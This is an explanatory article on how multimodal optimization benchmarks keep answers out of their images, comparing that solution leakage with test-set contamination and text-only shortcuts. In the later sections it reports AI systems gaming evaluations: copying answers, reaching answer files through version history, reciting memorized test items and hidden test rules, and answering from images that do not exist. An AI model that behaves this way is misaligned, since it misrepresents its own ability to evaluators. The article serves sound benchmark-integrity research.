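# Preventing solution leakage in the images of visual optimization benchmarks

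## What a visual optimization benchmark gives the model and what it keeps back

A visual optimization benchmark is a set of test problems for AI models in which part of each problem comes as a picture. The problem might be how to ship goods through a network, where to build warehouses, or in what order to run jobs on machines. The picture might be a network diagram, a site map, a chart of operations, or a matrix. It must contain the data the model needs to state the problem, but must not show the answer. Solution leakage occurs when the test input reveals the answer, so that the model can read it instead of working it out.

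### Optimization problems

Solving an optimization problem means finding the best choice that a set of rules allows. The textbook chapter *Mathematical Optimization* divides a model of such a problem into three parts. Decision variables describe the possible solutions, constraints are the conditions a solution has to satisfy, and an objective function measures how good each solution is.

A traveller's cabin bag may weigh at most 7 kilograms, and there are four things the traveller could pack: a laptop (3 kilograms), a pair of boots (4), a coat (2) and a camera (2). The traveller has scored how useful each would be on the trip, giving the laptop 8 points, the boots 7, the coat 5 and the camera 6. The weights, the scores and the limit are the instance data, the public facts of this one problem. Another traveller with different luggage would have a different instance of the same kind of problem.

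The decision variables are four yes-or-no choices, one for each item. The constraint is the weight limit, and the objective is the total score, which the traveller wants as high as possible. With a letter for each item, equal to 1 if it goes in the bag and 0 if it stays at home, the whole problem fits on three lines:

- maximize 8L + 7B + 5C + 6K (laptop, boots, coat, camera)
- subject to 3L + 4B + 2C + 2K ≤ 7
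- with L, B, C and K each 0 or 1

Those lines are the formulation. They contain every fact about the problem but not the items to pack, which someone has to find by searching. Of the sixteen ways to fill the bag, twelve stay within the limit. AMPL's *Mathematical Optimization* calls the set of permitted choices the feasible region, and the best choice inside it the global optimum. Here the best choice is the laptop, the coat and the camera, which weigh exactly 7 kilograms and score 19. That score is the optimal value, and the packing list is the decision output, the values that an optimizer chooses.

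The optimal value can be computed from the instance data with enough arithmetic. A benchmark is meant to test that computation, so it can give the model all of the data and still withhold the result.

Real problems differ from the cabin bag mostly in size and in how much translation into mathematics they need. The first example in *A Gentle Introduction to Optimization*, by Guenin, Könemann and Tunçel, concerns a company with 700 hours a month on one machine, 500 on another, and skilled and unskilled labour for hire at different wages. The company must decide how much of each product to make and how much labour to buy. Before any calculation, somebody has to find the variables, the objective and the constraints in that description. Trying every option is also impractical, because with fifty items the traveller would face more than a quadrillion possible bags. Practitioners therefore use a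 solver, a program that can find the best choice without listing them all. The summary of *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark* explains that experts usually have to write both a mathematical model and the code that a solver runs.

A benchmark needs the right answers to its own problems, so its designers write a program for each one, called the reference solver. It computes the optimum and certifies it, guaranteeing that no permitted choice does better.

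### The MM-OptBench package

In *MM-OptBench*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can do the expert's job when the problem combines text and images. They released the benchmark in May 2026 and revised the paper that November. Earlier tests of optimization modelling were almost all text. They added images because, in practice, the requirements often come as text while the numbers are in tables, maps, schedules and planning dashboards.

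The benchmark has 780 instances in six families. Network problems involve moving things through links of limited capacity. Location problems involve choosing which sites to open and which customers each should serve, and scheduling problems involve deciding when each job should run and on which machine. Planning problems cover decisions that carry over from one period to the next, such as which power generators to keep running. Routing problems involve finding short tours, and the last family, combinatorial and logical problems, includes a larger version of the cabin bag problem with several limits at once. The network and location families have five subcategories each and the other four have four, for a total of 26. Each subcategory has ten easy, ten medium and ten hard instances. The formulations have between 12 and 7,464 variables and constraints combined, with a median of 160, compared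 with five for the cabin bag problem.

Every instance is a folder of files, and the model sees only some of them.

| File | What it holds | Does the model see it? |
|---|---|---|
| `task_input.txt` | The goal, the rules and usually a guide to the picture's symbols | Yes |
| `visual_0.png`, sometimes also `visual_1.png` | The picture or pictures | Yes |
| `generate_visual.py` | The program that drew them | No |
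| `canonical_specification.txt` | The complete problem in words, for human auditors | No |
| `instance_data.json` | The instance data in structured form | No |
| `math_model.md` | The formulation | No |
| `solver_ref.py` | The reference solver | No |
| `solution_ref.json` | The optimal value and the decision output | No |
| `meta.json` | Difficulty label, random seed, solver details and similar records | No |

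The text is often short. For one network problem, it explains that the figure shows a transportation network, with a supply or demand at each node and a capacity and cost on each arrow. It then asks for an optimization model and code, without giving any numbers from the instance. A power-generation problem has a longer text that includes rules, such as a running generator having to stay between its minimum and maximum output. The only instance data in that text is that all three generators start switched off. The costs, the demand in each period and the output limits appear in the picture, across three panels. A model that ignored the picture could identify the type of problem but would lack the numbers needed to formulate it.

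The hidden files would help a model in different ways. With `instance_data.json`, it could skip reading the image but would still have to write the formulation and the code. Li and colleagues supply that file in a separate diagnostic called oracle reading, which doesn't count towards the score. `math_model.md` would give the model the formulation it is supposed to write. `solution_ref.json` contains the answer, and running `solver_ref.py` produces it, typically in a small fraction of a second.

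"Hidden" here means withheld from the model during the test. Li and colleagues have published the dataset and the reference solvers online under an open licence. Later models might therefore be trained on them, but that is a different problem from images that leak the solution.

One of the paper's own examples is small enough to follow on both sides of the divide. It is a job-shop problem: three jobs, each of which has to pass through three machines in its own fixed order, and no machine can handle two jobs at once. The goal is to finish the last job as early as possible. The picture gives each job a row of three blocks, and each block carries a machine and a duration:

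- Job 1: machine 1 for 2 units of time, machine 2 for 6, machine 3 for 7
- Job 2: machine 2 for 1, machine 3 for 5, machine 1 for 6
- Job 3: machine 3 for 8, machine 1 for 5, machine 2 for 8

The picture shows the nine durations but none of the start times, so the model has to work out the answer. This instance is small enough to solve by hand. Job 3 needs 8 + 5 + 8 = 21 units even if it never waits, so no schedule can finish before 21. The following schedule finishes at exactly 21. Machine 3 takes job 3 at time 0, job 2 at time 8 and job 1 at time 13. Machine 1 takes job 1 at 0, job 3 at 8 and job 2 at 13, and machine 2 takes job 2 at 0, job 1 at 2 and job 3 at 13. The optimal value is therefore 21, and the nine start times are the decision output.

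### What the model returns and how the benchmark scores it

The model must return a mathematical formulation, like the three lines for the cabin bag but usually much longer, and Python code containing a function named `solve()`. This function must build the problem, solve it and return a result in a set format.

For the official score, the evaluation program runs `solve()` for up to 1,800 seconds in an isolated environment with common optimization libraries installed. This limit is generous, since the slowest of the 780 reference solutions took 344 seconds. The program then compares the objective value from the model's code with the certified optimum. The two must agree to within one millionth by default, or one thousandth for some location problems whose reference values are rounded to four decimals. Code that crashes, runs out of time or returns a value outside the tolerance counts as wrong.

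Comparing values makes more sense than comparing schedules or packing lists, because a problem can have many equally good answers. In the job-shop example, job 2 could start its last operation at 14 or 15 instead of 13 and everything would still end by 21. The exception is a satisfiability problem, where the model must find a true-or-false assignment that meets a list of logical conditions. There is no best value to compare, so the program checks the model's assignment instead.

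The written formulation doesn't affect this score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that running the code is an imperfect test of whether two formulations are equivalent, and that it may miss some structural defects. Taken literally, the comparison for the job-shop problem would also accept a `solve()` function whose only line returned 21. A model normally couldn't produce that number without solving the problem, but it could copy it from an image that showed it.

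The main measure is pass@1, the percentage of the 780 instances that a model gets right with a single answer. Li and colleagues ran each model five times and report the average. The best model, GPT-5.4 from March 2026, reached 52.1%. They also report pass@4, which counts an instance as solved if any of four attempts is right.

### One record behind the picture and the answer

*GOBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the full instance in the text and repeats it in the diagram. It uses two network problems, maximum flow and shortest path. In the opening illustration, the task is to find the largest flow from A to D, and the text lists four links: A to B with capacity 5, A to C with 4, B to D with 3 and C to D with 6. The answer is 7, with 3 units going through B and 4 through C. The model must return a list matching each name to an index, a reconstruction of the network, a program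 for a solver and a proposed solution, and the benchmark checks each of the four. Because the text and the diagram hold the same facts, Chen and colleagues can measure the diagram's effect by running a model with and without it.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Fine-Tuning for End-to-End Combinatorial Optimization*, also give the exact numbers in text and add the image to make the structure easier to see. They trained a model to answer with a solution directly, such as a route, without writing solver code. A separate program then checks whether the solution obeys the constraints and how far it falls short of the best known solution. They state that they made the text and the image from the input instance alone, with nothing taken from a solution.

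In both of these designs, a cautious designer could remove detail from the picture, or even drop it, and the text would still state the problem. MM-OptBench can't rely on the text alone. Its pictures and text must be information-complete together, which means that between them they contain everything the model needs to write the correct formulation. The designers therefore have to put a lot of exact numerical data in each picture without giving away the answer.

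Some benchmarks generate the picture and the answer from the same source. In MM-OptBench, the text, picture, formulation, reference solver and recorded solution all derive from one structured record of the instance, which Li and colleagues call single-source alignment. Chen and colleagues similarly generate the text, the diagram and the solver's answer from a single seed. This helps keep the picture consistent with the solver's data. If someone drew the picture by hand and typed the data separately, an arrow might be labeled 8 where the solver had 6, and the benchmark would mark a correct reading as wrong. But in MM-OptBench the reference solver runs before the picture is drawn, so the optimal flow on each arrow is already available alongside its capacity and cost. A drawing program could easily print the flow too, so the benchmark needs a way to keep the solution out of the picture.

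## What makes a picture leak its solution

Under a rule that Li and colleagues call solver-safe disclosure, the pictures in MM-OptBench may show the public facts of an instance but must leave out whatever the optimizer decides. The rule is easy to apply to a delivery map, where it means not drawing the vehicles' routes. It is harder to apply when a designer adds a column of calculated figures to a table, lists the rows in an order that hints at the solution, or prints the best achievable score without the choice that achieves it. Li and colleagues have experts set the boundaries for each family of problems before the generator runs. An exact definition of leakage would also have to settle the harder cases.

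A smaller version of the cabin bag problem is enough to try out definitions. The bag now holds 10 kilograms, and the traveller has three items.

| Item | Weight (kg) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 |
| B | 5 | 20 |
| C | 5 | 19 |

A and B together weigh 11 kilograms, and so do A and C, so the traveller can pack nothing, any single item, or B with C. The optimum is B with C, which weigh exactly 10 kilograms and are worth 39. A alone is worth only 30, although it has the highest value and the highest value per kilogram.

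A benchmark could show this instance, along with the weight limit, in at least five ways:

- the plain table, exactly as above
- the shaded table, with the rows for B and C in grey
- the captioned table, with "best value 39" printed underneath
- the reordered table, which lists the chosen rows first and so runs B, C, A
- the ratio table, with an extra column for value per kilogram (5, 4 and 3.8)

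### Information about the answer

The simplest definition would be that a picture leaks if it carries any information about the answer. Information theory has a standard measure for this called mutual information, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With P for the picture, Y for the optimal value and H for uncertainty, the formula is:

I(P; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | P)

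The last term is the uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing the picture. A picture without a leak would have to score zero.

The plain table fails badly because its weights, values and limit fully determine the optimal value, 39, so the mutual information is as high as it could be. The same is true of any information-complete input. A picture could reach zero mutual information only by leaving out data that the model needs.

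One possible repair is to count only what the picture adds to the instance data, D:

I(P; Y | D) = H(Y | D) − H(Y | P, D)

But the data already leave no uncertainty about the optimal value, so both terms on the right are zero for every picture, including the one with 39 printed underneath. The repaired measure therefore classifies no complete picture as leaking, whereas the original classifies all of them that way.

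Computer security has a related distinction between sharing information and information flow. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean argues that Nondeducibility, an earlier model based on whether an observer can deduce anything about secret inputs, is really a theory of information sharing, and he develops a separate theory of information flow. The plain table and the solver's record share information because both depend on the same weights and values, but information has flowed from the record only into the shaded table.

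### Replacing the solution record

A designer can test whether information from the solver's record reaches the picture. The designer keeps the instance data the same, replaces the solver's record with a different one and runs the drawing program again. If the picture changes, part of it came from the record.

Security researchers call the underlying idea non-interference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* for computer systems whose users have different levels of access. As Rushby (1992) restates it in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, secret users don't interfere with public users if nothing they do can influence the outputs that the public users later see. His formal version runs the system on a sequence of actions, then on the same sequence with the secret users' actions deleted (or "purged"). The system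 is secure if the public users get the same output both times, for every possible sequence. Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference* liken this to zero-knowledge in cryptography, where one party can prove a claim to another without revealing anything else.

Goguen and Meseguer's definition is about users and commands, so the version for pictures is a reconstruction. Let draw be the drawing program, S the solver's record, and r the random seed and style settings. The requirement is:

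draw(D, S, r) = draw(D, S′, r) for every possible record S′

The seed has to stay the same, or harmless changes in layout would show up as differences.

For the bag, the true record is "B and C, 39", and a replacement could be "A, 30". This replacement leaves the plain table and the ratio table unchanged. It moves the grey shading to A in the shaded table, changes the number to 30 in the captioned table, and changes the order to A, B, C in the reordered table.

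The reordered table is the leak a human checker would probably miss. B, C, A is one of six possible orders, and nothing marks where the chosen rows end. But a model that knew that the chosen rows come first could recover the answer by packing rows from the top until one didn't fit. This works because the chosen items always fit together, and no leftover item can fit with them, since adding it would have raised the score.

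A picture can also leak the solution through what it leaves out. If the program drew only the rows for B and C, every number shown would be public data, but the choice of rows would come from the answer. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) formally defines this problem for programs that select the most informative facts about each case. Such a program is free of label leakage if knowing that it selected those facts doesn't change the probabilities of the possible answers.

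The designer has to replace the record before the solution can affect any file the drawing program reads. Suppose the solver saves the items back to the instance file with the chosen ones first, and the drawing program then reads that file. Replacing the record after the save would not change the picture, so the reordered table would pass the test. A ban on opening the solution file would also miss this leak. Rushby makes a similar objection to defining security by access rules, which a system can obey while defeating their purpose.

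*When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) describes a similar problem in predicting students' results from their early activity on an online learning system. The program must discard everything after the cutoff date before it combines or transforms any records, because filtering later can leave information from after the cutoff in the combined data. The equivalent in a benchmark is to replace the solution with a false record as soon as the solver finishes, so that every later step uses that record.

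Even that is too late if the generator started from an answer, as it does for some of Li and colleagues' graph-colouring problems. The task is to colour a set of points with as few colours as possible, so that no two linked points match. For these instances, the generator first plants a colouring by dividing the points into groups and adding links only between groups. If it also numbered the points group by group, the matrix of links would have an empty square on its diagonal for each group, and a reader could see the colouring at a glance. Replacing the solver's record wouldn't expose this, because the pattern was there before the solver ran. The planted groups must also be treated as secret, and shuffling the point numbers would hide them.

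A more basic gap is that the drawing program could solve the problem itself. For three items, it would only have to compare five possible bags, and it could then shade B and C using only the weights, the values and the limit. Replacing the record would not change the shading. Because the public data determine the answer, restricting the program to them can't guarantee that the answer stays out of the picture.

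### Making the answer cheaper to obtain

Shading that the program computed itself is still objectionable, because it saves the reader the work of computing it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of information that takes such work into account. Its opening example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the ordinary measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. A reader without that power would learn almost nothing from them.

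The definition starts with a set V of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. Given an input, each method assigns a probability to every possible answer. The reader's "surprise" is the negative logarithm of the probability that the method gave to the right answer, so a confident correct prediction brings almost none. H_V(Y | X) is the average surprise under the best method in the set when the reader has the input X, and H_V(Y) is the same without any input. The usable information is the difference:

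I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, processing data can increase the usable information in it, as decryption does, but can never increase the ordinary information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about calculated features in datasets, which create no new information but can make existing information more usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the converse case, where data contain a lot of information about an answer but in such a complicated form that little of it is usable. The plain table is a bit like that, since 39 is in it but takes a search to extract.

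Applied to pictures, which is again a reconstruction, a leak would be a picture with more usable information about the answer than the instance data have:

I_V(picture → Y) > I_V(data → Y)

A reader who can tell which bags are within the limit but can't compare their values would give each of the five permitted bags in the plain table a probability of one fifth. Learning the right answer would then carry a surprise of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If the same reader saw the shaded table and understood the shading, they would be certain the answer was B and C, and the surprise would be zero. The shading therefore leaks about 2.3 bits, whether the program copied the answer from the record or worked it out.

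The ratio column can make a reader's guess worse. A reader who has learned that packing the best ratio first usually works might put 90% on A alone and split the rest evenly among the other four bags. B with C then gets 2.5%, an eighth of what it had before, so the column gives the reader −3 bits of usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information can be negative for a single case, when a model would do better to ignore the input. The average over all cases can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring the input.

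The column would help if the limit were 11 kilograms. A and B have the two best ratios, and together they weigh exactly 11 kilograms and are worth 50, the most the traveller could get under that limit.

Whether a picture leaks depends on what the reader can do. A reader who can compare five bags gets the answer from the plain table, so the shading adds nothing. If V were large enough, no complete picture would leak. In MM-OptBench, a solver does the computing and the benchmark tests the writing of a correct formulation and program for it, so it makes sense to measure a leak by how much of that writing work it saves.

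The picture has to be compared with a clean listing of the instance data, because even a sharp picture makes the answer easier to obtain than a blurred one does. With that baseline, the test still rules out too much, since helpful data can reduce the work of finding an answer without leaking it. A table of distances makes the shortest tour of a group of cities easier to find than their coordinates do, and the ratio column helps when the limit is 11 kilograms, but neither contains a decision.

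### Which inputs are legitimate

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available". The target is what the model has to predict.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) lists illegitimate inputs among eight types of leakage. Its example is a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. A new patient wouldn't have a prescription yet, and for a patient who did, the prediction would be trivial. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, gives a similar example. The US company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, which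 doctors often prescribe because they already suspect an infection.

Pictures can have the same fault. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, part of the documentation for a dataset-checking tool, describes video frames that include the operator's display, with its crosshairs, range readings and target markers. These tend to appear after the operator has fixed on a target, so a model can learn to recognize the markers instead of the target. The drugs, the antibiotics, the markers and the shading on B and C all record a decision that someone made after at least partly working out the answer.

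Kapoor and Narayanan offer no general test of legitimacy, because they think the judgement needs domain knowledge and depends heavily on the problem. But an optimization formulation already separates what the problem gives from what the solver chooses, so a designer can ask a fairly precise question: could someone who had the instance data, but had never tried to solve the problem, have drawn this picture? The answer depends on what information the drawing uses, regardless of the order in which the programs ran.

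The following definition combines these ideas. It is a reconstruction and not a quotation from any of the works above.

A picture leaks its solution if it contains a feature that comes from solving the problem and that a reader could use to find or narrow down the decision output or the optimal value.

The feature might come from the solver's record, a planted answer or a calculation inside the drawing program. The condition about usefulness is needed because some features that come from solving don't give the answer away. For example, if the program printed the solver's running time in a corner, the picture would change with the record but normally wouldn't help anyone pack the bag.

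| Picture | After replacing the record | What the reader is spared | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | Unchanged | Nothing | No leak |
| Shaded table | Changes | The whole search | Leaks the decision |
| Captioned table | Changes | Working out the optimal value | Leaks the optimal value |
| Reordered table | Changes | The whole search, if the reader knows the convention | Leaks the decision |
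| Ratio table | Unchanged | Three divisions | No leak |

### Derived data and decisions

The ratio column is derived data, which anyone can calculate from the instance data by a fixed rule without comparing solutions. Li and colleagues count derived structures, such as cost tables and lists of feasible assignments, as public data when they are part of the problem's definition.

In their facility-location pictures, Li and colleagues draw a coverage circle around every candidate site to show which customers it could serve. Each circle depends only on the site's position and radius, so it stays the same whether or not the site opens. They leave out the lines that would join customers to the sites serving them. If the program drew circles only around the sites that open, each circle would still be accurate, but together they would reveal which sites to choose.

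A distance table is also derived data, but printing it wouldn't leak the solution to a travelling-salesman problem. For ten cities, it would save the reader 45 short calculations and still leave 181,440 possible round tours to choose from. Li and colleagues' travelling-salesman pictures show the cities' coordinates without the table, so the model has to work out the distances. Adding the table would make the problem easier and test a little less of the modelling.

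Some instances, such as the plain table, are so small that a person can solve them by eye. The table doesn't leak, because the reader does the comparing and nothing in the picture came from solving the problem. The job-shop problem from MM-OptBench is less obvious. Its optimal value is the total of job 3's durations, so a model could get full marks by adding up each row and returning the largest total. That makes the instance a weak test, but redrawing it wouldn't help, because the picture has to show the durations. DataEval makes a similar distinction for tasks that are too hard, which it doesn't count as leakage because no information has crossed a boundary that it shouldn't.

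The public data can also force a solution. If the bag held 16 kilograms, all three items would fit, so the traveller would pack them all for a value of 69. In facility location, a customer who is inside only one circle forces that site to open. The reader learns this from public data, so it isn't a leak either. Li and colleagues regard a nearly forced optimum as a flaw in an instance, and they reject facility problems in which every site has to open. This screening gives away a little information, because a model that knew about it could rule out opening every site before looking at the picture.

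The instance data determine the decision output except when optimal solutions tie. If A were worth 39 instead of 30, packing A alone would be as good as packing B with C. The data would still determine the optimal value but not which of the two bags the solver reported, so shading B and C would add information that the data don't contain. If the solver was equally likely to report either bag, the repaired measure of information, applied to the decision, would be one bit. The shading would be a leak even under scoring that accepts any optimal solution, because the reader could add the shaded values to get 39.

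When two optimal solutions tie, the designer can also run the replacement test by swapping one correct record for the other. Any change in the picture must then come from the solver's choice between them. This swap would miss a caption giving the optimal value, which is 39 in both records, so the designer should also try a false record.

A picture may also favour one optimum by accident. Alphabetical order puts A at the top of the table, which might nudge a reader towards packing it. That isn't a leak, because the order would be the same if the solver had reported B and C.

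### Grades of leak

Leaks differ in how much of the answer they contain. The four grades below are also a reconstruction.

| Grade | Example | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full decision | B and C shaded | Add 20 and 19 |
| Part of the decision | Only B shaded | Decide what else to pack |
| Optimal value only | "Best value 39" | Find a bag worth 39, if the benchmark asks for one |
| Bound or hint | "The best bag is worth more than 30" | Search among the bags that remain |

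How much a partial leak helps depends on the instance. With B in the bag, the remaining 5 kilograms are enough for C but not for A, so shading B's row reveals the whole answer. In a problem with fifty items, one shaded row would leave 49 choices to make. Printing the optimal value also reveals the answer here, because B with C is the only permitted bag worth 39. With fifty items, finding a bag that matched the printed value could take a long search. The value would still help, because the search could stop at the first such bag without proving that nothing better exists, and that proof can take much of a solver's time.

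Bounds vary the most in how much they leak, which in practice depends on how many candidate solutions they eliminate. "The best bag is worth more than 30" leaves only B with C, since every other permitted bag is worth 30 or less. "No bag is worth more than 46" eliminates none. The traveller could reach 46 only by cutting items into pieces and packing all of A with four fifths of B. Solvers routinely use bounds of this kind. Anyone could calculate this one from the instance data by solving an easier problem, so it falls on the border between derived data and a hint.

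Which leaks are most severe also depends on how a benchmark scores answers. In MM-OptBench, a caption with the correct number helps a model as much as the complete decision would, except in the satisfiability problems, where only the assignment can leak. In the work by Yan and colleagues, the model answers with a solution such as a route, so a line drawn along the best route would reveal the entire answer, while the route's length would give the model little to copy.

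## How solution leakage differs from test-set contamination and text-only shortcuts

A model that returns 21 for the job-shop problem with three jobs and three machines hasn't necessarily scheduled anything. It may have copied the number from a caption, which would be solution leakage. It may also have met the problem and its answer during training, inferred the answer from the wording of the question, or opened the benchmark's answer file. The score is the same each time, but each fault has a different cause and needs a different repair. The faults differ in where the answer is when the test begins:

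- In test-set contamination, the answer is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because the training data included test items or their answers.
- In solution leakage through a picture, the answer is in the test image.
- With a text-only shortcut, the question's wording and general knowledge are enough to answer a visual question. For example, only one of the options for a question about an X-ray might be medically plausible.
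- With answer-file access, the answer is on the computer where the model is working. This requires an agent, a model that can open files and run commands.

*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) notes that in SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, models could reach the official fixes through the code's version history. MM-OptBench keeps its answers in a `ground_truth` folder next to the image folder, so an agent could open them if it were given the whole package instead of only the model's inputs.

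### Each fault on its own

A benchmark can have any of these faults without the others. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, has no images that could leak a solution, and its problem statements don't contain the finished code. But *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), a study of contamination, describes a model that can recite 96% of the problems and their reference answers.

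The best example of a text-only shortcut without contamination is an experiment in *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). *Mirage* took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on the public training questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test set, the model beat every leading model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original language model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test. It never received the X-rays, so marks on them couldn't have given away the answers.

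Solution leakage can also occur alone. Suppose a designer generates delivery problems on the morning of a test, shows them to nobody, and leaves all the numbers out of the text. By mistake, the drawing program makes the roads on the best route slightly thicker. No model has seen the problems before, and they can't be solved from the text alone, but every picture contains the answer. Generating new instances wouldn't help, because the program would mark the best route in those too. If the designer then corrected the drawing program but left the solver's output where an agent could open it, the benchmark's only flaw would be answer-file access.

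Li and colleagues took MM-OptBench's problem structures from textbooks and existing collections but generated every instance themselves. GPT-5.4, the best model they tested, predates the benchmark's release, so memorized answers probably don't explain its score. A mistake in the drawing code could still have inflated that score by revealing solutions in the images, and Li and colleagues list hidden solution leakage among the remaining risks.

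The training data of later models, by contrast, may include the published solutions. A model that has learned those solutions could return the right number without solving the problem, even if no image leaks the solution.

### Four tests

A designer can test for these faults by changing one part of the benchmark at a time and rerunning the model. The table gives the expected change for a model that relies entirely on one source of answers. "Permuting labels" means renaming or reordering items such as cities, machines or answer options, and updating the reference answer to match.

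| Source of the model's answers | New instances | Blank image | Suspect mark erased | Labels permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and solving the problem | No change | Falls to the guessing level | No change | No change |
| Contamination | Falls | Stays high if the text identifies the problem | No change | Falls if the model remembered the labels |
| Solution leakage | No change | Falls | Falls | No change if the mark moves with the labels |
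| Text-only shortcut | Little change | No change | No change | Little change |
| Answer-file access | No change if the new answers are also within reach | No change | No change | No change if the file has the new labels |

Most of these results fit more than one explanation. If a model's score collapses when the image is blank, the original score could have come from reading the problem in the image or from a leaked solution, and only erasing the mark that reveals the solution would distinguish the two. Models also combine sources of information, so a designer should expect partial changes in score.

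### New instances and remembered answers

Of the four tests, new instances give the clearest evidence of contamination if they are as difficult as the old ones. They also need new random seeds, because rerunning MM-OptBench's generator with a recorded seed would normally recreate a problem whose answer is already public.

A lower score on altered versions of a benchmark's tasks doesn't prove that the model memorized the original answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes "benchleaking", in which test examples enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer trains on similar examples without using the test itself. In one experiment, two models attempted 89 programming tasks and then versions of the same tasks with small changes to the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The study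 treats these drops as a sign of benchmaxxing, though some of the decline could have come from the changes making the tasks harder.

Many benchmarks consist of real exam questions or real bugs, which nobody can generate on demand, so researchers have to look for signs of memorization in what the model writes. The main experiment in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses base models, which continue a piece of text and haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, let it keep writing after it had answered, and searched the extra text for other items from the same test. They counted an item only if the model had reproduced the complete question, any options and the reference answer, none of which was in its input. One model also reproduced a spelling mistake from a HumanEval problem.

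The study covered four models and 20 text benchmarks. It also reports an Anti-Hack score, which is each model's average score recalculated with every recited item marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval recited | OpenBookQA recited | Average score | Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0.0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0.0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
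| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The correction moves ERNIE from first place to last. It may remove too much, because a model could have solved some of the reproduced problems anyway, or too little, because a model can have memorized an answer without reproducing the whole item. All four models reproduced between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande, but some of these exact matches may not come from contamination. The test consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, and a model given one sentence of a pair can sometimes produce the other without having seen it before.

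Reciting is strong evidence that these models trained on test items, but the experiment doesn't show a trend because it didn't include their earlier versions. The evidence that contamination is getting worse comes mostly from a comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its hidden tests check that each voice stays within a certain range. When the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges, although the instructions didn't mention them. Across 66 tasks, an automatic judge found hidden rules of this kind in 51.5% of K3.1 Pro's lists and 9.1% of K3's. During ordinary attempts at 63 tasks, the figures were 14.3% and 1.6%.

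Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, report a trend in the opposite direction for bug-fixing. They look for evidence that a model's training data contained the official fix, in two steps. In the first, they give the model the beginnings of code snippets from the project and count how often it supplies the exact next word. They choose snippets that recur within the project, are rare elsewhere and are hard to guess from context. If a model that has never seen the project gets a hit with probability P₀, the probability of at least k hits in n attempts is:

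p = Σ C(n, i) · P₀ⁱ · (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

If P₀ is 10% and there are 20 snippets, six or more hits would occur by chance about 1% of the time. In the second step, Wu and colleagues check whether the project still contained the fix at the model's training cutoff.

This method gives a false alarm if a fix entered the project after the developer collected the data but before the stated cutoff. It misses a fix that the developer collected but the project's programmers removed before the cutoff, which happened in roughly 10% of samples. Wu and colleagues tested it on three models with known training data. It reached an AUC of around 0.9, so it would score a contaminated item higher than a clean one about nine times in ten.

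They then removed the contaminated items from SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench, two bug-fixing benchmarks. For most of the top ten leaderboard entries, the success rate on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% in relative terms (for example, from 50% to below 40%). Contamination might not explain the entire fall, because the remaining bugs may have been harder in ways that the difficulty labels don't capture. The effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which Wu and colleagues attribute to newer models being better at solving unfamiliar problems.

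The two trends are compatible, because a model can have seen many answers and still be able to solve most of the problems without them. Wu and colleagues measured how much scores depended on exposed fixes up to 2025, while the November study found models reciting test content in 2026.

Song tests for memory by giving a model the same bug in several separate sessions. A remembered fix should be the same each time, while reasoned fixes tend to vary. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted nine bugs five times each. For two of them, all five fixes were identical and close or equal to the official one, and the model wrote them in about five seconds without any analysis. For the six bugs it seemed to reason about, it took about 18 seconds and its fixes varied. Earlier reports had suggested contamination for three of the nine bugs, but the fixes for one of those three also varied. These are too few cases to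 estimate how often such reports are wrong.

The repetition test would need some adapting for optimization problems. A model that solves the problem should return the same optimal value every time, but so should a model that copies the value from a caption, so researchers would have to compare the formulations and code instead.

### Blanking the image

Removing the image shows how much of a score depends on it, but the result varies with the wording of the request. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from benchmark questions without telling the models. The models often described pictures that didn't exist and answered from those descriptions. Across six benchmarks, four leading models of late 2025 kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. When the researchers instead told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks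 tested. Benchmark designers often use this second kind of request to find questions that don't need a picture, so they may be missing some.

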